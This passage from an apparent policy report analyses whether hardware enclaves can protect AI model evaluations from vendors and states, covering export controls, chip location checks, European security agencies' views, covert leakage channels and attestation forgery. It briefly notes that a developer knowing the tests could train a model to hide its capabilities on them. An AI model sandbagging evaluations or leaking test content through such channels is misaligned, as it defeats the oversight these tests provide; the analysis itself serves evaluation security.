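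It is unclear from this account who disconnected Khan. The court may have done it to protect everyone else's service, in which case the threat of sanctions was enough to cut him off and Microsoft had to do very little. Later that year the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

In the other case, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara a few days later. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off without notice from its own data and from software it had paid for, although neither Indian nor American law required this. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the service. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

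Both cases involved office software and email rather than enclaves. They show that a large American operator will cut off an important customer within days when it sees a legal risk, even if its lawyers later find a way to resume service. Nayara got its service back in under two weeks, but an evaluator might have only that long to test a model before its release. The Nayara case also shows that the EU has this power, since Microsoft's European business gave it enough influence to interrupt a service in India.

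### How US export rules reach an enclave

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the export of goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. Its rules can still apply after the first sale, when a foreign owner ships an item to a third country or passes it to someone else in the same country. They also cover many chips made abroad, including NVIDIA GPUs made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends them to foreign goods that depend on American technology.

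The strictest rules apply to advanced AI chips, which include NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs but not most of the processors that Intel and AMD sell for ordinary servers. The rules also cover related software, so a firmware update for a controlled GPU may need a licence wherever the GPU itself would. Software published for anyone to download is generally exempt, and the exemption probably covers public certificates and revocation lists. A verification service fits these rules poorly because it transfers neither goods nor software to the customer. The government would more naturally stop such a service with sanctions, which can bar American companies from all dealings with a named person or organisation.

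In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its rules to computing power that customers use remotely. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. It creates two licence requirements.

| | Remote computing | Chips for five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
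| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips that the supplier knows will give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China | Supplying advanced chips to or within these countries |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, if the supplier meets reporting conditions |
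| Timing | Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence | From 19 November 2026 |

BIS will review applications under the remote-computing requirement case by case. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

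An evaluation like Google's 2026 pilots, which used an H100, needs only a tiny fraction of that. A Chinese evaluator could in principle rent such a machine without the rental alone triggering the requirement. But the rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, so an operator close to the limit might turn away small Chinese customers to be safe. Morrison Foerster advises multi-site operators to consider keeping the capacity that serves these customers separate.

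The rule can also affect hardware long after its sale. If a data centre buys GPUs for a permitted purpose and later begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must then obtain a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold and miss the 90-day deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus using the supply of future chips to influence how foreign companies use the chips they already have.

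Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini in one of Google's pilots. If the institute wanted to buy its own NVIDIA servers and run the enclave in Singapore, the supplier would now need a licence, whereas the exemption would normally apply if it rented the same chips there from an American cloud company. The rule therefore makes it easier for Singapore to choose the arrangement in which one state has power over both the vendor and the operator.

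A French or German evaluator needs no new licence under the rule, but the Secretary of Commerce can add any other country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the first five. A government that wants to stay off the list therefore has little guidance on what to avoid.

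### Is enclave access to weights an export?

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a US export control category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have needed a licence or an exemption to send such weights abroad. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including 4E091. No entry in the export rules now mentions model weights.

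Even under a control of this kind, the European evaluator's use of an enclave might not count as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that BIS has long distinguished between using software and receiving it. If a company hosts software on an American server and foreigners use it remotely, BIS has not counted this as an export as long as they cannot download the software and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS took a similar view of cloud computing power in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. The November rule narrows this exception for advanced chips but does not abolish it.

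An enclave in the United States fits the old distinction well because the evaluator receives only a score and cannot copy the weights. The developer would have a stronger case than a company that relies on ordinary access controls. However, BIS wrote its opinions about commercial software and has not published one about a model in an enclave.

The answer is less certain if the enclave is in Belgium, because the weights then cross a border. US rules do not treat a transfer as an export if strong encryption protects the data all the way from sender to recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The sender and recipient can be the same company. A developer could argue that it is sending the weights to itself, since only its approved code can use them inside the enclave. BIS could answer that the chip decrypts the weights in Belgium, on somebody else's machine. Even if BIS were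 right, the export would ordinarily need no licence today, because no specific control applies to weights going to Belgium.

So under current rules an American developer can probably let a European evaluator test its model in an enclave on either side of the Atlantic without an export licence. But sanctions may forbid any dealings with a particular evaluator, and separate rules restrict support for weapons programmes and for military intelligence in certain countries. The model's answers might also contain controlled technical information about dangerous pathogens, and showing those answers to the evaluator could itself be an export. The approved code in the running example avoids this last problem by releasing only a score.

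The January 2025 control was issued as an interim rule, and a future administration could quickly bring it back the same way. An evaluator planning a multi-year programme would need to allow for that, even though nothing currently prevents the programme from going ahead.

### Location checks in chips

American export controls are hard to enforce because officials seldom know where a chip is after its sale. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls depend on someone being able to verify who is using a chip and detect its diversion through a third country, but provide no means of doing either. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, is Congress's main attempt to fix this.

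The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

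*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the committee's text of the bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can hide the evidence, which is a fair criticism of audits at regular intervals. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031.

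By early December the Chip Security Act had a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since press reports in November listed it among three chip-security bills under consideration. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

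The most demanding option relies on timed signals. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer unless someone has copied its key. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further.

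CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a central system of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It describes the cost as feasible but not trivial, and predicts that the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. This measured case for the policy is stronger than the claim that pings would stop smuggling.

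The chip industry has disputed whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays the interview and notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond. It also describes Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that NVIDIA announced in December 2025 and that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in. That announcement makes it hard to believe that location checks are infeasible, though a tool for willing customers need not withstand smugglers'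 attempts to defeat it.

Foreign buyers' more serious objection is that the checks would give the United States lasting power over hardware they own. Although a ping only reports a chip's location and cannot switch it off, officials would have a running record of where other governments keep their AI chips and how many they have. Officials could also order the vendor to refuse updates or certificates to any chip that failed to reply, which would then lose its trusted status as described above. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Since BIS would certify that party, the arrangement would reassure American regulators more than it would a European ministry.

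NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against remote kill switches. The argument serves the company's commercial interest and has less force against a location check that the buyer knows about, but it applies fully to proposed chips that need a renewable licence. In one design Ansari describes, each authorised computation uses up part of an allowance stored on the chip. Whoever issues new allowances could stop the chip by withholding them, so an evaluator with its own servers and its own copies of every certificate would be no better protected than a cloud customer.

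Ansari finds that on-chip metering still requires research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Location checks could arrive much sooner and might be useful to the evaluator. Unlike an Intel attestation from Google's cloud, a timed reply could show that a GPU was near the agreed data centre, provided the evaluator could run its own servers or see the raw timings. It would not prove that the evaluation was running on that GPU, because an operator could borrow the GPU's attestation, as in TEE.fail.

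## What European security agencies conclude about enclaves on American chips

European governments run sensitive services on Intel and AMD processors, so their security agencies have had to decide how far to rely on hardware that another state has power over. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has answered in the most detail. It qualifies cloud services as protected from non-European law, and in October 2025 it published a separate judgement on enclaves. A French ministry choosing a cloud depends on the same American vendors as the European evaluator, although ANSSI was not writing about AI evaluation.

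### What SecNumCloud requires

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's set of requirements for cloud services. According to The Register's *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control. Then forgot about the processors*, the first version appeared in July 2014 and dealt only with cybersecurity. The current version 3.2, ANSSI's *SecNumCloud* (2022), also deals with foreign law. The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there. Section 19.6 adds three main rules:

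- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. Shareholders from outside the EU may own at most 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together, and they may not hold a veto or appoint most of the board.
- If the provider uses the services of a non-European company, that company must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. The rule also protects technical data about customers, such as logs, certificates and access settings.
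- An outside company that helps to run the service must leave the provider able to keep it going, either with the provider's own skills or with help available from at least two other companies. A supplier that itself holds the qualification is exempt.

None of these rules mentions the processor or its firmware. Aurélien Francillon, the EURECOM researcher who advises on cloud security through the French Academy of Technologies, told The Register that SecNumCloud has "no direct requirement for firmware backdoor prevention", because ANSSI chose to keep the document generic and mostly organisational.

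ANSSI evidently doesn't apply the second rule to chip vendors, since qualified operators still rely heavily on Intel and AMD. A strict reading could cover them, because Intel can sign firmware that would open an enclave and so arguably has a technical means of obtaining the data. Hardly any cloud could qualify under that reading. ANSSI's reasoning is probably that the rule concerns services, while a chip vendor sells a product. The same distinction matters in the dispute over who counts as a provider under US surveillance law.

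For roots of trust, SecNumCloud also requires a provider to use only certificates from an authority in an EU member state on its infrastructure. The ceremony that creates the master keys must take place in the EU with the provider present. ANSSI probably had ordinary server and administrator certificates in mind. But the certificate chain for an Intel or AMD attestation ends in an American root certificate, so a French cloud can follow this rule for its own servers while its enclaves rely on a key that no European controls.

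### Google technology under French control

On 17 December 2025, ANSSI qualified S3NS, a joint venture between Google and the French defence company Thales. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) covers rented machines, software platforms and containers for three years. It certifies that the service offers protection from non-European law.

Google supplies the technology, and S3NS runs the data centres and decides who has access. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes how S3NS handles Google's updates. S3NS first puts each one in a quarantine environment with no customer data. It opens the program files, checks them against security criteria and compares the new version's behaviour with the old one's before deciding whether to install it. S3NS also has access to Google's source code. About five million components change each year, so S3NS has to automate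 most of this work. Automated comparison would probably catch an update that started sending data to an unfamiliar address, but it could easily miss a subtle weakness like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG.

An enclave would benefit mainly from the change of operator. The simplest forgery in the running example needs Intel to certify a false key and Google to install it on an ordinary server. If a French company ran the servers, US officials could still order Intel to certify the key, but they could not order the operator to install it. They would have to break into the data centre or get a malicious update past the quarantine. Attestation usually depends on the vendor and operator not colluding, and that condition is much easier to rely on when they answer to different states.

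Critics think the French control is superficial. One deputy argued in a written question to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that S3NS and Bleu, a similar venture using Microsoft technology, look French but still depend on American technology. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, answered this criticism in a January 2026 LinkedIn post. He wrote that every cloud depends on electronic components whose design and updates Europe does not fully control, and that it is "pure fantasy" to think only hybrid services have this problem. He called SecNumCloud "a cybersecurity tool, not an industrial policy tool".

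Strubel is right about the chips, because a purely French company using Intel processors relies on Intel as much as S3NS does. But S3NS also has to inspect the software Google constantly sends it, so a hybrid service gives the United States another way to gain access.

He explained his reasoning under oath on 30 April 2026, in testimony recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). ANSSI looks at the levers a foreign state could use, whatever its present intentions, because technology choices last 20 or 30 years and alliances may not last that long. In 5G mobile networks, the supplier has to work directly on the live network, so the only remedy is to exclude some suppliers. In a cloud, a trusted European company can stand between the foreign supplier and the system.

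For ordinary computing, a chip vendor resembles a cloud supplier by this test. Intel doesn't need access to a running server, and its firmware normally arrives through the operator. Attestation is closer to the 5G case, because a relying party needs Intel's signature and no European company can issue it instead.

Strubel also testified that technology alone cannot protect against foreign legal powers, since encryption stops neither the CLOUD Act nor a cut-off. He is right about a cut-off but goes too far on the CLOUD Act, because a provider without the keys can hand over only encrypted files. SecNumCloud itself advises customers who want technical protection from the provider to encrypt their data under their own control. Encrypting stored files no longer protects the data once the provider's machines have to work on it in readable form, and enclaves are meant to protect it at that stage.

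### ANSSI's verdict on enclaves

ANSSI concluded in its October 2025 paper that enclave technology is "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system", or to meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud. The paper does not apply section 19.6 rule by rule, but its findings make the reasons fairly clear.

An enclave helps satisfy only the rule that non-European suppliers must have no technical means of obtaining data, and it does so only partly. It hides the contents of memory, but the rule also protects account details and connection logs, which stay visible. An enclave does not change who owns the provider, and it cannot keep a service running, since anyone who controls the server can switch it off.

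ANSSI also doubts that the memory protection would withstand a hostile administrator targeting a particular customer. Researchers have regularly defeated enclaves over the past ten years. Some sent unexpected interrupts from the hypervisor to change what a protected program did next. Others made an enclave run one instruction at a time and inferred its secrets from the pattern. The vendors do not claim to prevent several of these side-channel attacks. None of the main server products has been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, which has no profile for this kind of remote execution. ANSSI's paper is dated 1 October 2025. Four weeks later, TEE.fail showed how cheaply an operator could extract Intel's keys, which strengthens the case for ANSSI's conclusion.

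Customers often weaken the protection further by using the provider's other services, such as its databases or key management. They then have to trust the provider's whole environment, and ANSSI considers most of the enclave's advantages lost. Some providers advertise "confidential services" that supposedly run inside their own enclaves. ANSSI would treat these with the same caution as the ordinary versions, because customers cannot meaningfully attest them.

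Like the vendors, ANSSI treats manufacturers and state-level attackers in the supply chain as out of scope, because an attestation cannot show that the manufacturer has misused its own keys or firmware. On this point, it advises only that users with highly sensitive data must carefully consider the whole hardware and software supply chain.

ANSSI still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, and calls them a net benefit in most cases. They make it harder for another customer on the same server to spy through side channels, and for an administrator to read memory directly. ANSSI sees them as defence in depth, an extra layer behind other protections. It also encourages organisations to use enclaves on their own dedicated hardware.

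ANSSI advises customers who distrust their provider not to rely on an enclave at all. They must first move to a provider they trust, or run dedicated machines in a building they control. Customers who still expect attacks from the host should attest every layer, including the provider's own code, before they release any secrets. ANSSI considers this impossible with the confidential virtual machines that clouds now offer, although customers who control a whole physical server can already do it with enough expertise. Some clouds allow full attestation for the older kind of enclave that protects a single application, but these enclaves do not support GPUs. Both pieces of advice therefore lead customers running AI evaluations towards their own hardware.

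ANSSI's remedy removes the American operator but not the American vendor, because the evaluator's own server would still contain an American processor. The remedy also covers less hardware than an AI evaluation needs. ANSSI defines an enclave as only the main processor and memory, while a large model also needs a GPU from NVIDIA.

### Switzerland and Germany

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is much more favourable. Its technology brief *Confidential computing* (revised May 2025) recommends enclaves for security-critical applications wherever they are possible and affordable, and even credits them with strengthening digital sovereignty.

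The Swiss centre acknowledges that customers exchange trust in the cloud company for trust in the hardware vendor. The two companies could in theory collude, but the centre considers this "extremely difficult to carry out in practice, let alone keep secret". In the long run it expects a different solution, fully homomorphic encryption, which would let a cloud compute on data without decrypting it but is still too slow for general use.

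The two agencies disagree less than they seem to, because they apply different tests. The NCSC compares an enclave with an ordinary cloud machine, whose operator can read everything, and an enclave is clearly better by that standard. ANSSI asks whether an enclave can replace European ownership and control, a far harder test. A Swiss hospital worried about a dishonest cloud employee could reasonably follow the NCSC's advice.

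The European evaluator should give more weight to ANSSI. The Swiss argument about collusion applies to two companies acting for commercial reasons, but does not cover a government that orders both to cooperate and forbids them to talk about it. The Swiss company Crypto AG hid its arrangement with the CIA for decades, which also counts against the claim about secrecy. Five months after the NCSC wrote that attackers could not extract an enclave's keys "without considerable effort", researchers did so cheaply.

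Germany's position is less specific. Its federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told parliament that Europe depends on suppliers outside the EU for almost all strategically important IT components, including processors. The agency wanted technical analysis that does not depend on the manufacturers. It shares Strubel's diagnosis but does not say how far to trust an enclave.

Germany assesses cloud services under its own catalogue, C5. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that C5 is not recognised as equivalent to SecNumCloud, so Europe has no single standard for protection from foreign law. German industry is more optimistic than ANSSI. EuroCloud Deutschland's *Confidential Computing* (2025), a trade association white paper, promises in its subtitle that customers can be "Secure and Sovereign in the Cloud". Companies that sell cloud services have an interest in that conclusion.

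### The dispute over management processors

ANSSI's paper concerns what vendors and operators can do to an enclave. In May 2026, Francillon and John Goodacre, the British professor of computer architecture, publicly disagreed about whether an attacker could reach the management processor, a part of the chip that works outside the enclave. Intel calls it the Management Engine, and AMD calls it the Platform Security Processor. Both men accept that it could serve as a backdoor and that software alone cannot remove the risk.

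Goodacre bases his case on how the Management Engine uses the network. The engine has its own memory, clock and networking software, and it can share the main computer's network addresses, so a firewall cannot distinguish its messages from the computer's. An encrypted connection from the engine to an attacker's server would look like ordinary web browsing. Goodacre concludes that good network security reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. State intelligence services could still, for example, alter firmware in transit or get a certificate authority in their own country to issue false certificates, and he calls this remaining risk "the irreducible cost" of buying such chips.

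Francillon thinks it is a mistake to call SecNumCloud useless because of the Management Engine. He compares the Engine to a back door into a room inside a castle, where an intruder still has to get past the outer walls, which are network isolation, monitoring and a careful analysis of likely attacks. He expects these defences to stop everything except "very high-end attacks". He still takes hardware backdoors seriously, having once built one into the firmware of a hard disk with his colleagues. Three months after they presented it, leaked documents revealed that the NSA was already using the same capability.

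Much of Goodacre's evidence comes from office laptops. He wrote his risk assessment for companies that connect laptops and similar Intel machines to their networks. The Register also cites a security firm's finding that about 72 per cent of the business devices it observed were still vulnerable to one flaw in the engine after its disclosure. That figure is good evidence of poor maintenance, but weak evidence about the security of a well-run data centre.

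According to The Register, the main network route to Intel's engine on servers is the baseboard management controller, a separate chip that administrators use to start and repair machines remotely. Francillon worries more about this controller than about the engine. SecNumCloud offers some protection by requiring operators to separate administrative traffic physically or by encryption, allow only listed connections to administrative interfaces, and place detection probes wherever the system meets outside networks. Vetted staff must also supervise in real time any remote maintenance by outside technicians who have not passed the provider's background checks.

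The Register also mentions Fabricked, a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP protection that researchers demonstrated in April 2026 with a 100 per cent success rate. The attack is further proof that AMD's enclaves can fail, but an exploitable flaw is different from a hidden channel that would let AMD or the US government reach a remote machine. Nobody in the dispute presented evidence of such a channel.

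Francillon has the better argument for most organisations, because most attackers cannot get through several layers of well-maintained defences. The two men disagree less than they seem to about the evaluator in the running example, because the attacker it fears is the US government, and Francillon excludes that kind of attacker from his reassurance. The defences also depend on whoever controls them; in a Google data centre, Google controls the network filters, and a government that can compel Google can make it open them.

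### Isolating an AI evaluation

An ordinary cloud cannot block all outside connections, because its customers' programs need to exchange data with the rest of the world. Goodacre's disguised connection depends on this. An AI evaluation, unusually, can run for a few hours on a machine with no network connection and then return a single number. Staff could load the encrypted weights and questions, check the attestation with saved certificates, disconnect the machine and wait for the score. A management processor could then read everything in memory but would have no network to send it over.

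The score itself could carry a hidden message, but only a very short one. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions of about 500 characters each. At the usual 8 bits per character, the text is 4 million bits long. A score from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(1,001), or about 10 bits. Malicious firmware with complete control of the score would need about 400,000 runs to leak the whole test, or perhaps a tenth of that with good compression. Rounding the score to a whole percentage would cut the message to less than 7 bits. The firmware could still use a few bits to leak the answer to a question prepared in advance, such as whether the test mentions a particular pathogen.

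Other ways out of the machine need their own precautions.

| Way out | Precaution | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Network and wireless links | Disconnect or remove them before the secrets are decrypted | Someone reconnects the machine later |
| The reported score | Round it and limit the number of runs | A few bits per run |
| Running time and power use | Release the score at a fixed time; keep outsiders away from the power supply | Faint signals that someone nearby could measure |
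| Copies left in drives or firmware chips | Keep the machine locked up, or destroy its storage | Whoever has custody of the machine |
| People with physical access | Have both sides watch the machine | Bribery, or a device that neither side notices |

Isolation would also make a cut-off less damaging. Strubel warned that Europe's position would quickly become untenable if it stopped receiving updates, because services connected to the internet need constant patching. An offline machine is much less exposed to known flaws, so the evaluator could keep using old firmware for longer. The evaluator would still need the vendor for new chips, and a custodian with physical access could still exploit the old flaws.

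Disconnecting the machine does less to protect the accuracy of the score, because altered firmware can produce a wrong answer without sending anything out. It does force the forger to plan ahead, since nobody can send the firmware new instructions once the test has begun. A vendor that knew neither the questions nor the model beforehand would find it hard to program a believable false score into a chip, but it could still do something cruder, such as adding random errors that make any model look less capable.

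Moving the machine to Europe, as ANSSI's advice implies, would help the evaluator most, because its own staff could guard and inspect it. The evaluator would then depend much less on remote attestation. The American developer would become the distant party, with its weights on a server that Europeans could open and probe. A short score is too small to contain the weights, but an engineer with a memory probe might be able to copy them. SecNumCloud would not settle this worry, since ANSSI states that the qualification gives customers only contractual commitments, and no strong technical guarantee, against access by the provider itself.

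## When foreign governments, rival developers and international evaluators can rely on an attestation

An evaluator with an isolated machine in its own building can guard it in person and needs little from remote attestation. Most evaluators have no such machine and must decide how far to trust a signed report from a distant data centre. A sceptic who fears the state with legal power over the vendor and operator can argue against trusting it from four premises:

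1. The state can make the vendor or operator falsify an attestation.
2. The relying party would not notice.
3. The state has enough to gain.
4. No independent check exists.

The sceptic concludes that a valid attestation should not make the relying party any less worried that the state has interfered.

Premises 2 and 4 are about evidence. If a forged report looks exactly like a genuine one, and no other evidence distinguishes them, a valid report is not evidence against forgery. Premises 1 and 3 are about how likely a forgery was to begin with. An evaluator that thought forgery was very unlikely to begin with can therefore accept the sceptic's conclusion and still use the enclave.

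### How well the premises hold

The first premise is stronger technically than legally. Intel and Google could forge an attestation together, but no US court has publicly decided whether a company must sign something false. However, the sceptic's argument often doesn't depend on forced signing. If officials only want the European evaluator's questions, Google could tap the memory of a genuine enclave, and the questions would leak even though the attestation was accurate. US law gives officials a firmer basis for demanding this kind of technical help than for demanding a false signature, and the record of covert cooperation suggests that a state does not always need an order.

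The second premise holds for the report itself, but a false score may have consequences that the evaluator can see. Most models eventually go on sale, so the evaluator can put less sensitive questions to the public version and compare the results. Trask and colleagues describe another safeguard, used in the Google pilots. AVERI encrypted the prompts, which came from MLCommons, then decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. A forger would have needed a believable answer to every question, rather than the one plausible number needed in the running example, but could still have produced those answers by running a milder version of the same model. Full answers also give malicious firmware more room to hide a copy of the questions in the encrypted traffic, and a leak, unlike a false score, may never have any visible consequence.

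Whether the state has enough to gain depends on the test. Questions about biological weapons could show Washington what a European government knows or fears, and officials could pass them to an American developer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the tests could train a model to hide its capabilities on them, or to behave safely only on those tasks. By contrast, the Singapore institute's prompts in the Google pilot dealt with harmful content in Singapore's own context, and an intelligence agency seems unlikely to risk a scandal to read those.

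The fourth premise is too strong as worded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among the ways states could check each other's AI work, and none of these relies on the chip vendor's honesty. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A forgery against one evaluator might need only a handful of accomplices. The premise is close to true for a single enclave test today.

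### An example with numbers

Suppose the European evaluator considers three possibilities before it checks the attestation. The enclave may be working as claimed. A rogue employee or a hacker, for example, may have tampered with it without the vendor's help. Or the US government may have arranged a forgery. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Possibility | Before the check | Chance of a valid report | The two multiplied | After a valid report |
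|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest enclave | 89% | 1 | 0.890 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary tampering | 10% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| State forgery | 1% | 1 | 0.010 | 1.1% |

The last column uses Bayes' rule, dividing each product by their sum, 0.901. The valid report cuts the risk of ordinary tampering from one in ten to about one in 900. The risk of state forgery rises slightly because the report nearly rules out ordinary tampering. The odds of an honest enclave against a state forgery stay at 89 to 1. State forgery's share of the total risk rises from about 9 per cent before the check to about 91 per cent after it.

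The result depends on how hard forgery is for an ordinary attacker. After TEE.fail, an evaluator might think that a dishonest employee with access to the right machines has an even chance of producing a valid report. Raising the probability of successful forgery from 0.01 to 0.5 leaves a 5.3 per cent probability of ordinary tampering after the check.

If the enclave also passed an independent test that exposes half of all state forgeries, the risk of state forgery would fall from 1.1 to about 0.6 per cent.

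With the numbers in the table, a sound test is about 81 times as likely as a compromised one. If a compromised test is worthless, the evaluator should therefore run the test unless a leak would do more than about 81 times as much harm as a sound result would do good. Most safety tests easily meet that standard, but one that reveals a gap in a country's defences against an epidemic might not.

The table rightly gives much of its space to ordinary risks, because evaluators already lose control of their questions without any state's involvement. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 31 models that found strong evidence that roughly half had been trained on leaked test data. Much of that leakage may have been accidental. An enclave mainly protects against this kind of loss, and that protection holds whatever the US government may be able to do.

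### Would exposure cost the state too much?

Defenders of enclaves can answer the third premise by arguing that a state would damage its own industry if a forged attestation were discovered. The United States has AI exports at stake. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a federal programme, created by an executive order in July 2025, that bundles American infrastructure, tools and models into ready-made AI systems for allies. Proof of one forged attestation would give every customer a reason to consider other suppliers.

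Suppose, for illustration, that a forgery has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, and that exposure would cost American chip and cloud companies $50 billion in sales. The expected cost is $5 billion, more than almost any set of test questions is worth. A government that weighed the whole national interest would rarely take that risk.

However, the officials who decide on an intelligence operation do not pay for the lost sales, and they may believe they can keep it secret. Customers also have few other suppliers, so their threat to leave is less credible.

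Events in 2026 also suggest that concern for reputation only weakly restrains the US government. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were now under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Another company had claimed that it could get past Mythos's safeguards, and the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments now doubted whether they could depend on US AI, a harm the administration had publicly done to its own export industry.

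It lifted the controls less than three weeks later, so commercial and diplomatic pressure may have had some effect. The comparison is also imperfect, because the damage from an open restriction that officials defend on security grounds is easier to repair than the damage from a deception. The risk to their reputations makes routine forgery very unlikely and gives Intel and Google a strong reason to fight an order, but it protects much less against a single operation that officials consider vital.

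### Four relying parties

The vendor's home state adds a new danger only if it has no easier way to get the secret the enclave protects. If the state can order the owner to hand the secret over, a weakness in the enclave makes little difference.

| Case | Secret most at risk | State that would want it | Can it compel the owner directly? | New danger from the vendor's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
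| A foreign government tests a US model | The tests | United States | No | Serious for sensitive tests, small for others |
| Two rival US developers | Each one's weights and tests | United States, though each developer mainly fears the other | Yes | Almost none |
| A Chinese or European developer puts weights on US hardware | The weights | United States | Usually not | Serious, especially in a US cloud |
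| An international body tests for many states | Many states' tests, plus the truth of the scores | United States | Only the US developers | Serious, and shared by every member |

In the running example, a foreign government tests a US model. The US government can go to the developer for the weights, so the enclave does not put them at any new risk. The US government could also get a false score without forging anything, by pressing the developer to load a specially prepared model. The attestation would then accurately report the hash of the wrong model. Schnabl and colleagues propose a second attestation that ties the public version of the model to the tested one, which would make this harder.

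The evaluator's test questions are different, because the US government has no power over the evaluator. But the realistic alternative to an enclave is to test the model through the developer's ordinary interface, where the developer would see every question and officials could demand any copies it kept. An enclave protects the questions much better from the developer and no worse from the US government. The danger is that the evaluator, trusting a valid attestation, will upload questions it would otherwise never have let out of the country. It can reasonably rely on the attestation for questions it would have sent through the interface under a good contract, but not for those it must keep from the US government.

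Suppose a US developer wants to run its private tests on a US rival's model. Each fears misconduct by the other, and attestation is good evidence against that. The US government could order either company to hand over its secrets without involving Intel or NVIDIA. The June letter shows how directly the government can deal with a developer.

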